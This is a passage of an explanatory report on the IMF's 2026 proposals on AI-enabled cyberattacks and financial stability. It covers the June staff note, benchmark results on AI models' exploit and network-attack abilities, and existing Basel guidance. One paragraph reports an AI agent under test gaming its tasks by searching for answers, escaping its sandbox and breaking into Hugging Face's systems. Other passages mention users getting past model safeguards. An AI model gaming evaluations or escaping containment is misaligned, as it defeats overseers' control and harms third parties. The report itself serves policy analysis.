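# The IMF's May 2026 proposals on AI-enabled cyber risk to financial stability

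## What did the IMF propose in May 2026?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of 191 member countries that monitors the international monetary system, advises governments on economic policy and lends to members that have trouble meeting their payments abroad. Its blog post of 7 May 2026, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (from here on, the May post), argued that AI models had become so quick at finding and exploiting software flaws that cyberattacks now threatened financial stability, meaning the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working under strain. It asked authorities to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to prevent a breach at one firm from bringing down others.

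*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a longer IMF staff paper of 30 June 2026 (the June Note), says that supervisors have traditionally put operational resilience second to financial resilience, such as whether a bank has enough capital, but that it is growing in importance. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep its critical services running, or restore them quickly, through a disruption. The IMF staff think the balance has to shift because many financial firms run the same software and rent computing power from the same few cloud companies. One flaw can therefore cause a correlated failure, in which many firms go down at once for the same reason.

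### What the IMF can and cannot do

The IMF cannot regulate banks, fine them or order them to install software updates. It influences policy mostly through surveillance, which its *What We Do* describes as regular health checks of members' economic and financial policies, with advice to governments on what to change. The Executive Board's 2012 decision on surveillance, summarised in IMF (2015), stresses dialogue and persuasion. Under that decision, the IMF cannot require a country that is promoting its own stability to change policy solely for the good of the international monetary system.

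Such advice can still influence governments. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, points out in *IMF surveillance* (2018) that a government that ignores IMF advice may risk its access to IMF loans and financial markets. That pressure falls mainly on countries that need to borrow. It probably has little effect on the United States or the larger European states, where many of the banks and technology companies most important to AI-enabled cyber risk have their headquarters.

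Two other channels focus more closely on the financial sector. The Financial Sector Assessment Program, which dates from 1999, examines one country's financial system in detail, and the Executive Board discusses a report of the main findings, according to the IMF's *Factual Statements*. The IMF also gives technical help, which it calls capacity development, to officials who want to write better rules or train examiners. Cyber risk already features in both, as Adrian and colleagues note, so the IMF can use them to press its May proposals country by country.

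Putting the proposals into force is up to others:

- Standard-setting bodies are international committees, such as the Basel Committee for banks, whose standards bind no one until national authorities adopt them.
- Legislators can turn a recommendation into law, as the European Union did for operational resilience with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025.
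- Supervisors examine individual firms and can make them correct weaknesses.
- Central banks often run the main payment systems, and they lend to banks that run short of cash in a crisis.

### What prompted the post

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. Every major operating system and web browser had some of them. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Without human guidance, the model had also developed many exploits, which are working methods of using a vulnerability.

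Anthropic called these flaws zero-days, meaning that the software's developers had not known of them. In a narrower sense, which matters more to a bank, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers begin to use before a fix exists. Attackers can use the flaw until developers have written a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, and every user has installed it. The IMF authors thought the speed of models like Mythos favoured the attacker, because finding and exploiting a flaw can take less time than patching it.

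Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to selected companies and software maintainers for defensive work. Five days after the announcement, CBS News interviewed Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director (*IMF chief Kristalina Georgieva on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"*, 2026), and asked about an urgent meeting on the model that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had held with Wall Street leaders. Georgieva replied that the world lacked the ability to protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks, and added that "time is not our friend on this one." She wanted more attention to guardrails for financial stability, though she did not say what they should be, and asked the major central banks to work together.

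The May post followed within four weeks. It described Mythos as an early sign of faster attacks, and also cited a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 intended to equip defenders. It acknowledged that attackers were still held back because few people had access to such models, and because the closed, specialised software that banks use is harder to attack than open-source code, which anyone can read. According to the post, both protections were likely to erode quickly, and restricting access was unlikely to substitute for durable defences. By October, access had already widened somewhat, with Anthropic offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify.

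### Who wrote it, and what kind of document it is

Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar wrote the proposals, according to *'Claude Mythos' rattles the IMF* (Becker, 2026), an article on a German technology site. The IMF's April video release, *3Q Global Financial Stability Report* (2026), lists Adrian, the most senior of the three, as financial counsellor and director of the Monetary and Capital Markets Department.

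Much of the press described the post as something more substantial. The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026) called it a "new report" and a "study", and Profit's *IMF warns AI-powered cyberattacks could threaten global financial stability* (2026) also called it a "new report". PYMNTS's *IMF Recommends New Resilience Standards to Counter AI Cyberattacks* correctly called it a blog post, but the headline suggests a published set of standards, which does not exist. The post is about 900 words long, and roughly half of it describes the danger.

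The IMF gives three reasons for concern in that half of the post. Attacks become more dangerous when AI can find and exploit flaws at scale. They can spread between finance, energy, telecommunications and public services because these sectors share digital foundations. Dependence on a few software platforms, cloud providers or AI models also increases the damage from each exploited weakness. The post's first financial claim is that extreme losses from a cyber incident could strain funding and raise doubts about solvency. It refers to "IMF analysis" for this claim but gives no figures.

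### The proposals

The IMF proposed a "resilience-first policy framework" that opens with three priorities for policymakers: robust resilience standards, supervision focused on systemic transmission channels, and close public-private collaboration. The other measures either add detail to these priorities or extend them across borders.

**Resilience standards** specify how well a firm must withstand and recover from disruption. The post's only reference to them is the phrase "robust resilience standards", which could mean new international standards, stricter national rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

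The IMF wants firms to adopt **controls that stop attacks spreading**, because defences "will inevitably be breached." In the terms of the June Note, lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first system entered to others in the same network, and the blast radius is the greatest damage that one breach can do before it is contained. For example, an attacker who takes over an employee's laptop may be able to reach the payment system from it, but if the network is divided into sealed sections, the attacker has to break in again at each boundary. The IMF acknowledges that such controls are often costly and complex, yet ranks them among the most effective tools against AI-enabled attacks. It offers no evidence for the ranking, though the ranking does follow from its premise, since firms must rely more on internal barriers if an AI model can find the first way in faster than anyone can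 close it.

**Response, recovery and continuity.** Supervisors should look beyond prevention to how a firm responds to an attack and restores its systems, and whether its critical functions continue in the meantime. Elsewhere, the post mentions business continuity, disaster recovery and good cyber hygiene (the routine upkeep of systems).

**Supervision of systemic transmission channels.** A transmission channel is a route by which trouble at one institution reaches others. The post lists loss of confidence, interrupted payments, shortages of cash, and fire sales, in which firms that need money quickly sell assets at the same time and push prices down. A supervisor who examines banks one at a time could find each in reasonable order but miss that they all depend on the same supplier.

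**Cyber stress tests and scenario analysis.** In a cyber stress test, a supervisor assumes that an attack has succeeded and checks how firms respond and recover. Scenario analysis, which is broader, means working through the consequences of an imagined event, often on paper. The IMF calls both "indispensable" but doesn't specify how often they should be run, how severe they should be, or what counts as a pass.

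The same sentence includes board-level oversight of cyber risk in the framework. A bank's directors would then be accountable for that risk, along with its technology staff.

The IMF proposed **public-private work on threat intelligence and incident response**. Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how, and through which flaws. Companies hold much of this information because they run the networks under attack, while governments hold other parts and coordinate the response to large incidents.

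**International coordination, information sharing and capacity development.** The IMF is concerned that uneven oversight could weaken a financial system that crosses borders. It is especially concerned about emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs), which have fewer resources and may draw attackers looking for weak defences. It proposes closer coordination between countries, more information sharing, and more training and technical help. Training and technical help is the only item on the list that the IMF can supply itself.

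In its discussion of AI as a means of defence, the IMF also asks supervisors to assess whether firms that use AI to detect attacks or check code are investing in integration, governance and human oversight. Firms will benefit from using AI in these ways only if they make those investments.

### How specific the proposals are

The May post sets no deadline, threshold (such as a maximum time for restoring payments) or metric for progress, so a finance ministry that wanted to comply would have trouble knowing when it had done so. It addresses its requests to "policymakers" and "authorities" and gives no task to any named body. It also does not mention the Basel Committee, DORA or any other existing standard or law, so a reader cannot tell which rules the authors think fall short.

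The post states that "existing measures remain relevant" but must be "expanded and sharpened" for faster and more automated attacks. The proposals are therefore new mostly in emphasis, giving more weight than before to recovery and to failures that many firms share. Draft rules were unlikely in a 900-word post by an organisation without regulatory powers. Finance ministers and central bank governors can see from the post that senior IMF officials now class the problem with bank runs and market crashes, and supervisors who already want more money for cyber work can cite it.

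### What the June Note added

IMF staff added some detail in the June Note, which the IMF's record lists as 20 pages long. Two more officials, Marina Moretti and Mahvash Qureshi, joined the three who wrote the May post. Like the post, the Note is not an official IMF position, since a disclaimer attributes the views to the authors and not necessarily to the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The Note sets out seven policy actions for national authorities. The table pairs each with the nearest proposal in the May post; the pairings are an interpretation, since the Note doesn't provide them.

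| June Note action | What its text asks for | Nearest May proposal | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Update cyber risk surveillance | AI-enabled attacks as part of financial stability monitoring | Supervision of systemic transmission channels; scenario analysis | Indicators of dependence on key digital services and of AI capability |
| 2. Strengthen third-party AI service provider oversight | Wider use of existing frameworks to cover major cloud and AI providers | None; the May post treats this dependence only as a risk | The whole action |
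| 3. Enhance cross-sector cyber coordination | Central coordination across finance, energy, telecommunications and transport | Public-private collaboration; information sharing | National coordination centres and joint exercises beyond finance |
| 4. Expand cyber simulation exercises | Tests of recovery at many firms at once, with the effects on capital, cash and markets | Cyber stress tests; scenario analysis | Operational and financial effects in one exercise |
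| 5. Develop AI-specific disclosure and transparency standards | Prompt, standardised reports of cyber incidents from firms to supervisors | Information sharing, loosely | Minimum contents for a report |
| 6. Advance international coordination on AI governance | Common approaches to safety evaluation, disclosure and baseline safeguards | International coordination | Evaluation of the AI systems themselves |
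| 7. Establish frontier AI monitoring capacity | Enough money, staff and expertise at supervisors and firms | Capacity development, in part | Checks on resources in every country |

The headings of actions 5 and 7 do not match their contents. Action 5 covers the reporting of cyber incidents, although its heading suggests that firms should publish facts about their AI. This reporting includes quick notice of a serious incident, structured information on the functions affected, and later updates on containment and recovery. Action 7 is about budgets and staffing, not the national unit for watching frontier models that its heading suggests. The closest the IMF staff come to proposing such monitoring is a suggestion under action 1 that authorities track when AI capabilities cross thresholds that would sharply shorten the time for a response.

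Action 2, on critical third-party providers, is the most substantial addition. These are outside companies, such as cloud firms, on which many financial firms depend for important services. The May proposals raised concerns about this dependence but included no measures for the providers. In June, Adrian and colleagues asked authorities to find out which providers large parts of the system rely on and how easily firms could replace them. They also asked authorities to develop ways to assess the providers' resilience directly, where the law gives them the power to do so. That condition matters because banking supervisors in many countries have no authority over the companies that sell computing power to banks.

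Action 4 makes the May call for stress tests more concrete. A conventional exercise tests whether a bank can restore its systems. The Note proposes also testing how a long outage would affect the bank's capital and supply of cash, whether missed payments would spread a cash shortage to others, and whether forced sales would follow. A central bank could then judge whether a technical failure would turn into a financial crisis.

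Some of the May proposals, including resilience standards and board oversight, have no numbered action of their own. More surprisingly, neither do the controls that stop attacks spreading, although the Note's opening summary lists them first among its points of emphasis. An earlier passage in the paper recommends dividing networks into segments, strictly controlling who can enter which system, and zero-trust design, in which a network keeps checking users and devices after they log in. The authors evidently did not change their minds between May and June, but an official using the seven actions as a checklist would miss these controls.

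The advice after the numbered list includes a recommendation that central banks should allow for cyber risk in their contingency plans, including their plans to provide liquidity (ready cash) in a crisis. A solvent bank whose systems are down may be unable to receive money it is owed, and may have to borrow to meet its own payments. This recommendation does not appear in the May post, though the idea is credited to the IMF's Global Financial Stability Report of April 2024.

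For emerging market and developing economies, the Note proposes more than "capacity development." It singles out the smaller software vendors that build custom applications for these countries' payment systems and exchanges, where flaws often take longer to patch. Because computing power is scarce, the Note would give priority to searching this software for weaknesses with frontier AI tools. It describes the IMF's own role as surveillance, technical assistance and bringing countries together, all of which the IMF could already do before Mythos.

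### Later IMF posts

The IMF returned to the subject twice later that year. In July, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) repeated the calls for exercises and information sharing. It also called for system-wide mapping of dependence on AI, minimum resilience standards for key providers and plans for outages that hit many firms together. In October, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) made stronger cyber defences one of three policy priorities, citing better incident reporting and resilience testing as examples. It again mentioned oversight of critical third-party providers but added no new measure.

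## Why does the IMF treat AI-enabled attacks as a threat to the whole financial system?

Banks have dealt with hackers for decades, and a break-in has usually been a problem for one bank. The IMF staff do not claim that AI has produced new kinds of attack. What worries Adrian and colleagues is scale: with AI, attackers can find and use flaws in common software faster, more often and at many more firms at once. The argument that this endangers the whole system has four steps:

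1. AI cuts the time and cost of finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them.
2. Financial firms share software, cloud companies and payment networks, so a single vulnerability can expose many of them.
3. Attackers can therefore disable many firms within a short time, before the firms have installed a patch.
4. Missed payments, lost confidence, shortages of cash and forced sales spread the damage to firms that nobody attacked.

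There is much better evidence of what AI models can do in a cyberattack than of how an attack would spread through the financial system. Researchers can measure the models' abilities on test systems. But no cyberattack has yet set off a financial crisis, so claims about how one would spread rest on simulations, small incidents and outages that had other causes.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

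In October 2026 Vamvakidis and Wu reported that in more than 70% of cases so far that year, software providers had almost no time to patch a vulnerability before attackers exploited it. In 2021 the share was less than half that, and providers usually had almost 300 days to produce a fix.

A chart in the June Note, based on data from the website Zero Day Clock, shows a similar pattern. In the chart, time to exploit is the time between a vulnerability's public disclosure and the first confirmed attack that uses it. The zero-day rate is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure.

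Figures of this kind count only the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, so they don't show that most new flaws are exploited quickly. They may also exaggerate the recent trend. If the data are grouped by year of disclosure, a flaw disclosed in 2026 but first exploited in 2028 is missing from today's figures for 2026, while those exploited quickly are already included. The time to exploitation was also falling before Mythos existed, so AI can explain only part of the decline.

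The security company Rapid7 reported a somewhat less alarming figure, with 71% of exploitation beginning within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A week still leaves little time to test a patch and install it across a large bank.

Attackers sometimes exploit flaws before a patch exists. They exploited two flaws in Citrix NetScaler, which manages traffic into company networks, for weeks before Citrix fixed them in September 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks*). In October, investigators examined a remote-access device made by the software company Ivanti. Its owner had installed every available patch, but attackers had broken in using flaws unknown to Ivanti (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited*). Ivanti had fixes for two of the three flaws and was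 still working on the third. That month's Patch Tuesday, when Microsoft and other companies publish their fixes, listed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities, a record.

The number of serious software flaws being discovered has also grown. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, counted new vulnerabilities that an industry scoring system rates as critical. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The economists warn that the count also rises because there is more software and more people are looking for flaws. Defenders make many of the new discoveries, which is good in the long run, but each one adds to the patches that banks have to install.

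Speed matters again once an intruder is inside. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first system entered to others in the same network. Its average for 2025 was 29 minutes. Adrian and colleagues call this a 65% reduction over the year, while Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, a BIS paper, call it a 65% increase in speed. These are different quantities:

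- If the time had fallen by 65%, the average for 2024 would have been about 83 minutes (29 ÷ 0.35).
- If the speed had risen by 65%, it would have been about 48 minutes (29 × 1.65).

CrowdStrike's published average for 2024 was 48 minutes, so the BIS wording is right and the time fell by about 40%. The average covers criminal intrusions whether or not the intruders used AI.

### What AI models can do in tests

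The figures above show that attackers are fast, but provide little evidence of how much AI contributes to their speed. Controlled tests provide better evidence of this.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested in *ExploitGym* whether AI models could turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. They collected 898 real vulnerabilities from widely used programs, the part of Chrome and similar browsers that runs web code, and the core of the Linux operating system. For each one, the model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to gain unauthorized control. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos, succeeded on 15.

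Those totals come from software with its standard defences switched off. Results with the defences on are more relevant to a bank. When the researchers repeated the successful attempts that way, 45 of the Mythos exploits and 21 of the GPT-5.5 exploits still worked, or 5% and 2% of the full set.

Even so, these results probably understate what the models could do. Each model had a single attempt at each task, and when the researchers allowed Mythos six hours, it was still producing new exploits after the first two. Wang and colleagues also left out of the main score cases where a model broke in through a different flaw from the one assigned, which happened 69 times with Mythos and 90 times with GPT-5.5. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit.

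Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, builds cyber ranges to test the rest. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must work through without human help. The table gives results for three ranges. The results for the first two come from Crisanto and colleagues, and those for the third, Zero Energy, come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

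| Cyber range | What it simulates | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps, up to about 20 hours' work for a human expert | Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5-Cyber 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | The control system of a power plant; 7 longer steps, about 15 hours' work | Mythos Preview 3 of 10; GPT-5.5-Cyber 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

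The Zero Energy result, published on 1 December 2026, is a large advance on the spring's results. In April the best model could sometimes take over a network that AISI had designed to be beatable. By December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, were finding routes the designers had not intended, in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

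This doesn't prove that the models could take over a bank, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 points out. The lack of a defender probably matters most. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), researchers added an AI defender to simulated networks that an AI attacker had previously taken over completely. The attacker's success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario. That is a big improvement, but a 55% success rate would still worry a bank. The experiment dates from April, before the GPT-6 models, and both attackers and defenders have better tools now.

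In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The cost of attempting an attack has also fallen so far that money is no longer much of an obstacle, though estimates vary a lot. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in July that the computing for one full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. AISI's estimates are much lower. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run on a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, but GLM-5.2 got stuck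 partway through the attack. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy cost about $50.

An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI was internally testing an AI agent on tasks based on ExploitGym, with safeguards relaxed. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Crisanto and colleagues recount that it searched for the answers instead of solving the tasks. It escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which used AI to detect the intrusion, reported limited access to internal data and credentials. The agent had more computing power and freedom than an ordinary customer would get, but this time the target was a real company defending itself.

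### From one flaw to many failures

Better attack tools threaten the financial system only if many firms can fail together. Firms that run the same software share its vulnerabilities, and an attack on a supplier they share can halt their operations without touching their own systems. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that authorities have few standard measures of how much firms depend on the same software and suppliers, so nobody can say with much confidence how large the exposure is or where it is worst.

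The IMF's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, whose third chapter covers cyber risk, gives a small example. In 2023 a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment) on one cloud service provider caused simultaneous outages at about 60 US credit unions. Credit unions are small, and the outages had little effect on the wider financial system. A similar attack on a provider used by the largest banks would be far more serious.

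Doing this to many firms is harder when each one has to be attacked separately. A shared vulnerability may let an intruder into 50 banks, but each bank's network is different. Crisanto and colleagues note that attackers still have to choose targets, keep their access and avoid detection. Until recently this took skilled people, who could work on only a few targets at a time.

AI weakens this limit because models can do much of the work that people had to repeat at each target. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies and took data on up to 195 million people. Crisanto and colleagues report that two commercial AI products, Claude Code and GPT-4.1, did much of the technical work, including analysing data from hundreds of servers, which would normally have needed a team. Neither product was a Mythos-class model. The attacker still directed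 the operation and broke into several agencies by hand, and ordinary precautions such as patching would have dealt with many of the flaws.

The IMF's argument also leaves out attackers' motives. Attackers can break into a bank without causing an outage. Those who exploited the Ivanti flaws seemed to be after passwords and data, and thieves generally do better if the bank keeps running. Stopping many banks at once usually takes an attacker who wants them to stop or doesn't care if they do. Aldasoro and colleagues list states that seek disruption among the possible attackers, along with criminal groups that use ransomware. A criminal group could also cause a wide outage by accident if it attacked a supplier without knowing how many banks depend on it.

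### From failed systems to financial stress

In the April 2024 chapter, IMF staff used data on reported cyber incidents to estimate the extreme losses that the May post mentioned only in general terms. They found that these rare, very large losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. Actual losses are likely to be much higher once indirect costs and damage to reputation are included, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024).

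A loss of $2.5 billion could destroy a small bank. But the largest US banks earn more than that in a quarter, so direct losses alone are unlikely to bring down the financial system.

The chapter also found modest and somewhat persistent deposit outflows at smaller US banks after cyberattacks, but no significant "cyber run", meaning a bank run set off by a cyberattack. That is fairly reassuring, but these were attacks on single banks whose customers could see that other banks were fine. If several banks were down on the same day, customers might reasonably wonder whether their own would be next.

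Payments are a more convincing route to a crisis. Banks pay each other through accounts at the central bank, and they rely on money that comes in during the day to cover what goes out. Suppose an attack leaves a large bank able to receive payments but not send them. The figures in this example are invented and in billions of dollars. On an ordinary day, the large bank pays banks A, B and C as much as they pay it, and every balance ends where it began. On the day of the attack, its outgoing payments fail, while the other banks, which don't yet know, pay as usual.

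| Bank | Balance in the morning | Paid to the large bank | Received from the large bank | Balance at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 40 | – | – | 85 |
| Bank A | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Bank B | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the afternoon Bank B owes Bank C 4, and Bank C plans to use that money to pay Bank A. Bank B has nothing left, so both payments fail, although neither involves the bank that was attacked. The four balances still add up to 90, but nobody can use 85 of it.

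Bank B now needs cash. It could sell bonds, but if many banks did that at once, they would cause the fire sale that the IMF fears. It could borrow from Bank A, but Bank A has only 5 left and may want to keep it until it knows what is happening. Or the central bank could lend Bank B 4, which would be enough for both payments, since Bank C would pass the money on. The shortage is easy to fix in principle, if somebody notices it in time and the lending systems work.

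In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used data from the main US network for large payments to estimate that if any one of the five most active banks could not send payments, the effects would spread to 38% of the network on average. If banks responded to the uncertainty by hoarding cash, missed payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily GDP. Trouble that started at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could also impair a significant part of the system. Outside suppliers added risk by connecting banks that otherwise had little to do with each other.

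This study is probably the best evidence for the last step of the IMF's argument, but it is a simulation, and the damage depends on how people behave. Banks that stopped paying the stricken bank within an hour would lose much less than banks that kept paying until evening. The study also assumes that the attack succeeds, so it doesn't estimate how likely that is. AI affects that likelihood, and perhaps the number of banks hit at once, but not how the shortage spreads.

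Real payment systems have failed for hours at a time without an attack, and Adrian and colleagues cite two cases to show that such trouble can spill into core markets:

- **The Bank of England, 14 August 2023.** A technical fault stopped the system that settles the UK's largest payments for about six hours. It delayed some house purchases, but the Bank settled the day's payments before it closed.
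- **The euro area, 27 February 2025.** A hardware fault interrupted TARGET Services, which settle large payments and securities trades between banks, for most of the working day. Some people received wages or benefits late.

These cases partly support the IMF's argument. A single fault did stop payments across a whole economy, and a correlated failure would look the same from outside. However, neither outage caused a run, a bank failure or a fire sale, so the system can evidently cope with losing payments for part of a day. An attack could be worse because an intruder may also damage backups or leave operators unsure whether their records are correct, and restarting could then take days.

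### Have the two protections lasted?

In May the IMF expected two protections to erode quickly: restricted access to the most capable models, and the closed software used in finance.

Restricted access lasted about two months. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it ended on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the general public with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Three days later, concern about a way around the safeguards prompted a US government order that led Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The government lifted the order on 1 July, after Anthropic added a new safeguard.

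A set of filters now keeps most people from using these capabilities. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits in the ExploitGym test, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had done anything. Events in June showed, however, that people do find ways past them.

Filters are much less useful on open-weight models, because anyone can download these models, run them privately and remove the filters. In July AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made.

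Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed far below the newest closed models in July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. But it completed a simulated network attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot has since released the model for download, so nobody can recall it.

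It is less clear how much protection closed software still gives. ExploitGym doesn't test this, because the models received the source code for every task. Adrian and colleagues seem undecided. They list AI's limited effectiveness against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor, but they also say that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised code that few human attackers can read. An attacker may not need to start with a bank's own software, since attackers have already found flaws in closed products from Citrix and Ivanti. Once inside, an intruder can look for ordinary weaknesses such as badly stored passwords.

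Reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest that attackers have already taken advantage of wider access. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

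By 22 October, central banks were monitoring a global cyber threat, and security agencies were urging organisations to update their systems immediately or take them offline, according to *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026).

None of these reports shows how much of the increase is due to AI. The Japanese figures come closest to measuring it, but they cover all kinds of organisation, and one breach at a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers. The NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. That fits the IMF staff's view that AI adds scale rather than new methods, and gives some support to people who think the alarm is overdone.

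### The sceptics' case

Crisanto and colleagues found that large financial institutions' reactions range from treating frontier AI as a potentially systemic threat to believing that existing risk management can handle it. The less worried institutions have several good points.

The most obvious reason to doubt the warnings is the record so far. The IMF wrote in April 2024 that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic", and that has not clearly changed as of autumn 2026, despite the increase in attacks. Every year without a crisis is some evidence that the system is sturdier than the warnings imply. The usual reply is that most of this record comes from a time when serious attacks needed rare skills. This is fair, but the argument weakens the longer capable models are widely available without a disaster. Fable 5 has been public for only six months, so it is too early to tell.

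Sceptics also say that most breaches have ordinary causes, such as weak passwords and known but unfixed flaws. If so, banks should address these before they worry about AI that discovers new flaws. Data from Verizon, a telecommunications company, partly support this. Its yearly study of breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

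But the best support for the IMF's side comes from the same study, which Crisanto and colleagues cite. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and by using stolen credentials in only 13%, the first time that unpatched software was the most common way in. AI can attack continuously and at low cost, which makes it well suited to exploiting known flaws that stay open for months. It therefore makes neglecting basic security more dangerous, even if it never finds a new flaw.

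Crisanto and colleagues mention accusations that Anthropic was playing up the dangers of Mythos to draw attention to its products. An AI company does have a reason to make its models sound powerful, but the case for concern no longer depends on Anthropic's claims, since AISI ran its own tests and the strongest results now come from a competitor's models.

The IMF's later position is also milder than its May headline. Its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026 named cyber threats as one of three prominent risks, along with a fall in AI-related asset prices and a sharp rise in government bond yields. In *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* ("IMF calls for action to guard against three major financial stability risks"), 耿 and 刘 (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua report the IMF's view that these risks would not necessarily threaten stability on their own, but could become systemic if weaknesses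 in the financial markets amplified them.

On that view, the damage from an attack depends a good deal on how healthy banks are when it happens. Vamvakidis and Wu reported that in the IMF's adverse scenario, a financial shock rather than a cyberattack, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. If a long payment outage came during such a downturn, banks would have more reason to suspect that a bank that had stopped sending payments was in financial trouble, and to hold on to their own cash.

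## Which cyber rules already applied to financial firms?

When the IMF published its May post, international committees had already issued cyber guidance for financial firms, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had rules that supervisors could enforce. These texts covered much of what the IMF asked for, including board oversight, recovery plans and testing. They were weaker on failures that many firms share.

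### International guidance

The main international text for banks is the **Basel Committee's principles for operational resilience**. The Committee, whose members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, published them in March 2021. The Basel Committee (2021) meant them to cover pandemics, technology failures and natural disasters as well as cyber incidents. The current text, in the Basel Committee's *Operational resilience* (2026), has seven principles:

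1. **Governance.** The board approves the bank's approach and decides how much disruption to its critical operations, such as payments, the bank will accept.
2. **Operational risk management.** Staff look continually for threats and for weaknesses in people, processes and systems.
3. **Business continuity.** The bank tests its plans against "severe but plausible" scenarios.
4. **Mapping.** It records the people, technology, buildings and outside firms that each critical operation depends on.
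5. **Third parties.** Before it signs a contract, it checks that the supplier is at least as resilient as the bank itself.
6. **Incident management.** It keeps plans for response and recovery, and updates them after incidents, including those at other firms.
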